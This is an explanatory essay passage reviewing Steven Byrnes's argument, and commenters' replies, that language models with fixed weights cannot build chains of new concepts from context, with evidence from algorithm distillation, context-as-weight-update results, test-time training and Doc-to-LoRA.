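Byrnes illustrates the first two premises with a deep Q-network, a system from 2013 that learned to play Atari games by trial and error. Suppose a transformer trains on a record of the Q-network's first million steps of learning, predicting each move from the moves before. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. The Q-network would keep improving over the next ten million moves and might discover strategies that aren't in the record. Byrnes expects the transformer to do neither, even with all ten million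 moves in its context.

Solomonoff's ideal predictor would succeed at this, because it considers every program, including the one that trains the Q-network. A transformer can only find the closest match among the computations it can perform. Byrnes adds that even ambitious searches for new learning algorithms have covered a space of only about 100 bits, far less information than the source code of one such algorithm contains. But those searches had to train a separate learner to evaluate each candidate, and gradient descent doesn't. TabPFN is one strong learning algorithm that gradient descent has found, though it handles one table at a time and doesn't carry over what it learned from one table to the next.

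Byrnes accepts that models learn a little from context. He agrees with von Oswald and colleagues' finding that activations can imitate a few steps of weight updates, and he thinks future models might match what a group of human geniuses could do in one minute. He also says that his argument doesn't imply that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence.

### A model that has never encountered linear algebra

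Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which developers remove linear algebra, and everything derived from it, from a language model's training text. After training, they put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail and would also be unable to develop the subject further.

His reason is that a linear algebra textbook explains most of its concepts in terms of its other concepts. A sentence about what happens to a matrix after a row operation means nothing to a reader who knows neither term. A human student would need weeks or months to learn the material, but her brain would change as she worked, and such sentences would start to make sense. If she could send her finished notes back in time, they would hardly help her earlier self, who would still have to do the learning.

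Byrnes said in the discussion that nobody had run this experiment, but that observations of real models fit his prediction. He noted that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pre-training data, that people doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar concepts, and that models struggle with large private codebases that resemble nothing on the internet. This evidence is weak because models that learn new concepts slowly would show the same pattern as models that can't learn them at all.

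It is also hard to say which successes would count against Byrnes's view. When a commenter pointed out that models can already complete programming tasks that take people eight hours, he replied that this needn't involve any learning. He argued that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about 100 years without sleep, could do such tasks by recombining what they knew. He could say the same of ARC-AGI-3, because its objects and goals may be familiar even though its environments are not. The linear algebra experiment is valuable because its outcome would be harder to explain this way.

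Researchers could run a similar test. In 2025, He and colleagues trained language models only on text available before given dates, so that knowledge of later events could not contaminate research on historical data. A researcher could explain a later idea to such a model in its prompt. For linear algebra, though, the training text would have to stop in the mid-nineteenth century, and so little text survives from before then that the model would probably be weak at everything. Filtering linear algebra out of modern text instead would also remove much of physics, statistics and computing. A failure would therefore be hard to interpret, but a success would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view, provided that the filter had removed all the linear algebra.

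The closest evidence comes from translating Kalamang, where Gemini got little from the grammar book's explanations, as Byrnes would expect. But a language that can be translated into English mostly expresses familiar concepts, so the task tests the use of written explanations but not the third premise, that new concepts form a long chain.

### Whether notes are only more textbook

A commenter named Alex agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra experiment but thought further scaling might change this. Within a forward pass, information in a transformer can't move from later layers to earlier ones, but the model can make it available to the earlier layers by writing it down. After working out what a matrix is, a model could write itself an explanation, which its early layers could process quickly on the next pass. The model also stores the keys and values it computed at earlier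 positions, and Alex argued that for the next forward pass these serve the same function as updated weights.

Byrnes replied that the textbooks and the model's notes together amount to a longer textbook. The textbooks probably already contain the explanation that Alex imagined the model writing. If understanding eigenvectors takes more successive steps than a forward pass has, no textbook can remove that limit, even one the model wrote. He said in a footnote to the post that replacing one forward pass with 10,000 passes of written reasoning would not change his argument.

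Alex answered that some near-future model might understand a new concept within one pass if the explanation suited it well enough. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to write such explanations. The model might write several, identify which ones didn't help, and learn to produce analogies that suit its own early layers. Alex conceded that this would be messy and very inefficient, but thought the way people developed linear algebra was too. He also doubted that pre-training alone would build the necessary machinery.

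They disagree about the fifth premise, that notes don't help. Stored activations alone don't solve the problem of depth. Suppose a model needs ten layers to understand matrices from a passage in its context. Later positions can use the result only from the eleventh layer on. If understanding eigenvectors then takes ten more layers, that result is available only from the twenty-first. A 100-layer model would run out of layers after ten concepts that each build on the last, no matter how many tokens it had stored.

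A good note could reset this count. If the model can describe an eigenvector in words that its early layers already handle, the next pass may need only ten layers to understand it instead of twenty. Let $d_k$ be the number of layers the model needs to understand the best possible description of the $k$-th concept in a chain. If some number $D$ satisfies

$$d_k \le D \quad \text{for every } k,$$

a model with somewhat more than $D$ layers could keep adding concepts for as long as its context lasts. If $d_k$ keeps growing, a model with fixed weights and a fixed number of layers will eventually get stuck. Byrnes needs $d_k$ to grow, and to grow fast enough that linear algebra is already out of reach. Alex needs only that good descriptions exist and that training can teach a model to find them.

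A model that can't understand a concept in a single pass can still use it by working through the definition in writing, but this may be slow. If every concept is defined by five uses of the concept one level below, spelling out a concept at the tenth level takes $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, steps. Saving intermediate results would reduce the number of steps, but the model would have to identify which ones were worth saving. Byrnes accepts that a language model can in principle compute anything with written steps, but he compares this to emulating a computer without understanding what it is doing.

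That is a fair reply to the proofs of universality, which don't show that a model would write useful steps. But the claim that 10,000 passes change nothing is too strong, because written steps greatly increase the number of computations that can depend on one another. The model's notes could also be better than the textbook, even though both are text, because the textbook was written for people, while a model could test its own explanations against problems and keep the ones that help. The fifth premise is therefore plausible for current models, but Byrnes hasn't established it as a limit for all models.

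Another participant found Byrnes's argument convincing for ordinary transformers but asked what would happen if the first layer could look back at the last layer's state from the previous token. COCONUT and the full-bandwidth transformer have this kind of feedback. The early layers might still be unable to use the new concepts, since their weights never change. But the weights might only need to contain a rule for learning, while the activations came to represent the concepts. When another commenter suggested a network with a very large internal state, Byrnes agreed that a billion stored numbers could in principle serve as a billion weights, but he thought that training would never find such a solution in practice and that it would be far too slow to run.

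### Attempts to distil a learning algorithm

Researchers have run small versions of the experiment with the Q-network. In 2022, Laskin and colleagues introduced algorithm distillation. They recorded reinforcement learning agents as they improved at many related tasks, then trained a transformer to predict each action from the whole history before it. On new tasks from the same families, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next with no change to its weights.

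Byrnes thinks this result is misleading. Someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game boss may then beat it in two, but only because they have learned the boss's weak point, not how to learn. Likewise, a transformer may have learned good strategies from its teacher's history and only need to work out which one suits the current task. This is the earlier distinction between task recognition and task learning. Byrnes proposes cutting off the recordings well before the teacher has finished improving, then checking whether the student improves beyond anything in its training data.

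A commenter, glazgogabgolab, offered a later system, GLA, as a counterexample. GLA trained on a single task, but its developers scrambled the images and controls in many ways so it couldn't memorize the solution. The commenter first took one of the paper's graphs as evidence that GLA had surpassed its teacher. Byrnes objected that the teacher had probably continued training beyond the part shown, and the commenter agreed. GLA's training data had skipped ahead through the teacher's history, so it covered about eight times as many attempts as the graph appeared to show.

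OmniRL, the other example from the discussion, is stronger. It trained on many randomly generated decision problems and then adapted to standard benchmark tasks it had never trained on, improving as it gained experience. This is hard to explain as copying a teacher's strategy for a known task. But according to the same commenter, OmniRL did no better than conventional agents trained for each task, and it works only with a limited list of possible observations and actions. Another commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate a rule for choosing among slot machines. The network had trained on histories of 50 steps but kept learning until step 100.

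These results count against the broadest version of Byrnes's claim, that no training process can teach a network with fixed weights to keep learning. A rule that counts wins and losses can keep improving its estimates forever, and activations can hold the counts. But none of the examples requires the network to form a concept and then use it to form another, so they don't count against his narrower claim about new fields of knowledge.

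*Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) comes closer to the general problem by training a network to find its own method for learning a series of image-recognition tasks. The network is a fast weight programmer, meaning that one part of it rewrites another part as it processes its input. The paper also reports limitations compared with methods that start from a pre-trained model, and calls for larger experiments.

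### How far activations can replace weights

Alex's claim that stored activations can do the work of weights has some mathematical support. In 2025, Dherin and colleagues showed that, in a simple transformer layer, adding context has exactly the same effect on the output as removing the context and changing the layer's weights. Let $W$ be the first weight matrix of the small neural network that follows attention, $a$ the list of numbers it would receive without the context, and $a + \delta$ the list it receives with the context. The change in weights that has the same effect is

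$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2},$$

because multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives $W\delta$, which is what the context contributed. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, with Dherin as a co-author, extended the result to the kind of layer in Google's Gemma models.

With single numbers in place of lists, suppose $W$ is 3, $a$ is 2 and the context adds 1 to $a$. The output is $3 \times (2 + 1) = 9$. Without the context, the layer would need a weight of 4.5 to give the same output. If $a$ is 4 for another token and the context again adds 1, the output is $3 \times (4 + 1) = 15$, and the equivalent weight is 3.75. The same context therefore corresponds to a different change in weights for each token.

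In ordinary learning, one change to the weights affects everything the model does afterwards, whereas the equivalent change in Dherin and colleagues' result has to be computed again at every token, with the same limited number of layers. Like Xiong and colleagues' formula, the result holds even for a network with random weights. It shows that context can affect a layer as a weight change would, but not that the effect improves the model's understanding or overcomes the limit on depth.

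Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) offers a better test of whether stored activations can hold what a model has learned. Normally, a model fills its store of keys and values by reading a document once. *Cartridges* proposes using orders of magnitude more computation to train a much smaller store for the same document. The extra computation is worthwhile if many people will ask questions about the document, as they might with a codebase or a patient's medical record.

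In an ordinary store, the first layer's entries reflect little more than each token's identity, because no earlier layer has processed the context. In a trained store, gradient descent can set the entries to anything, so even the early layers can receive information that took thousands of steps to work out, while the model's weights stay fixed. If someone trained such a store on linear algebra textbooks, a model that didn't know linear algebra might then be able to use the concepts. That would make the second premise wrong in one respect, because activations would have held the new knowledge. But gradient descent would have done the learning, so Byrnes could still say that the model had not taught itself from its context.

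### Methods that change the weights

Some newer methods don't keep all the weights fixed. In test-time training, a model continues to update some of its weights while people are using it. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* introduces a version called TTT-E2E. *Learning Long Context at Inference* describes how Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues limited the model's attention to a window of fixed size and trained the model on the context as it went, so that its weights would retain what had left the window. As the context grew, accuracy and the time needed for each new token both stayed stable.

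NVIDIA also describes a variant, TTT-KVB, in which each layer contains a small network $f_\theta$ whose weights $\theta$ change during use. For a token with key $k_t$ and value $v_t$, the layer takes a gradient step such as

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \lVert f_\theta(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2 ,$$

which makes the small network better at recalling the value when given the key. Each step starts from the weights that the last one left behind, so the number of successive updates grows with the text. A model that made one update per 1,000 tokens would make 1,000 updates over a million tokens. How much serial depth this adds depends on the form of $f_\theta$. If it only multiplies by a matrix, the depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates, as in Mamba.

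Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026, trains a second network to read a document and immediately produce a small change to the language model's weights. This approximates the effect of further training on the document without taking many gradient steps during use. LoRA, the format of this change, replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are much smaller matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a LoRA of rank 8 contains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as the original.

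The commenter mishka cited Doc-to-LoRA as a reason to doubt that language models have an inherent disadvantage in continual learning. Byrnes replied that it wasn't the kind of learning he meant. The second network, which produces the weight update, also has fixed weights and limited depth, so a whole textbook of unfamiliar concepts might be as unintelligible to it as to the language model. Updating after every chapter might work better if the new weights helped with reading the next one, but the second network would have to use them too.

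Changing the weights can also overwrite old knowledge with new knowledge, which reading from context avoids. In one experiment, ordinary training on new facts reduced a model's score on an unrelated set of questions by 89%, and training with LoRA reduced it by 71%. A method that updated only the memory slots most specific to the new facts reduced it by 11%, and the model learned just as much. Open-ended learning requires learning new facts without forgetting others, but this is much easier than acquiring a new set of concepts.

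If one of these methods let a model master a new field, it would remove the practical limit Byrnes describes. It wouldn't refute his argument, which is about models whose weights don't change. He expects that somebody will eventually invent real continual learning, in the form of code that updates weights. But he doubts that a closed group of language models could come up with useful new concepts and train them into their own weights.

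Many applications may never reach the limit. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Dean Ball, who writes about AI, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had looked through his old projects, found a data problem from two months earlier and planned around it. He compared this to what a software engineer learns on the job. Byrnes would call it keeping track of information rather than building new knowledge. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a similar distinction, suggesting that weight updates might let a model form abstractions it didn't have before.

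### New mathematics as evidence

Mathematicians often solve old problems by inventing new concepts, so mathematics is a natural place to look for them. In the discussion of his post, Byrnes said mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their achievements, had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. A model that proved hundreds of new theorems might seem to refute him.

The model could write its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Such a proof is good evidence that a theorem is true, as long as the formal statement means what the model claims. Mathematicians would still have to check any result without a Lean proof.

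Even if every proof were correct, the theorems might not contradict Byrnes. A model can prove a difficult theorem by combining known methods in a way nobody had tried, and Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether its ideas are new. When a commenter cited a mathematical system that relied on Lean, Byrnes replied that human mathematicians developed their subject for thousands of years without a proof assistant to tell them which arguments were sound.

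The proofs also wouldn't show where any new ideas were stored. If developers had trained the model on its own successful proofs, a concept from one proof could have entered its weights before it began the next. Better evidence against Byrnes would be a series of papers in which the model defined a new concept, used it to define further ones, and used those to prove theorems it could not otherwise prove, all without any training in between.
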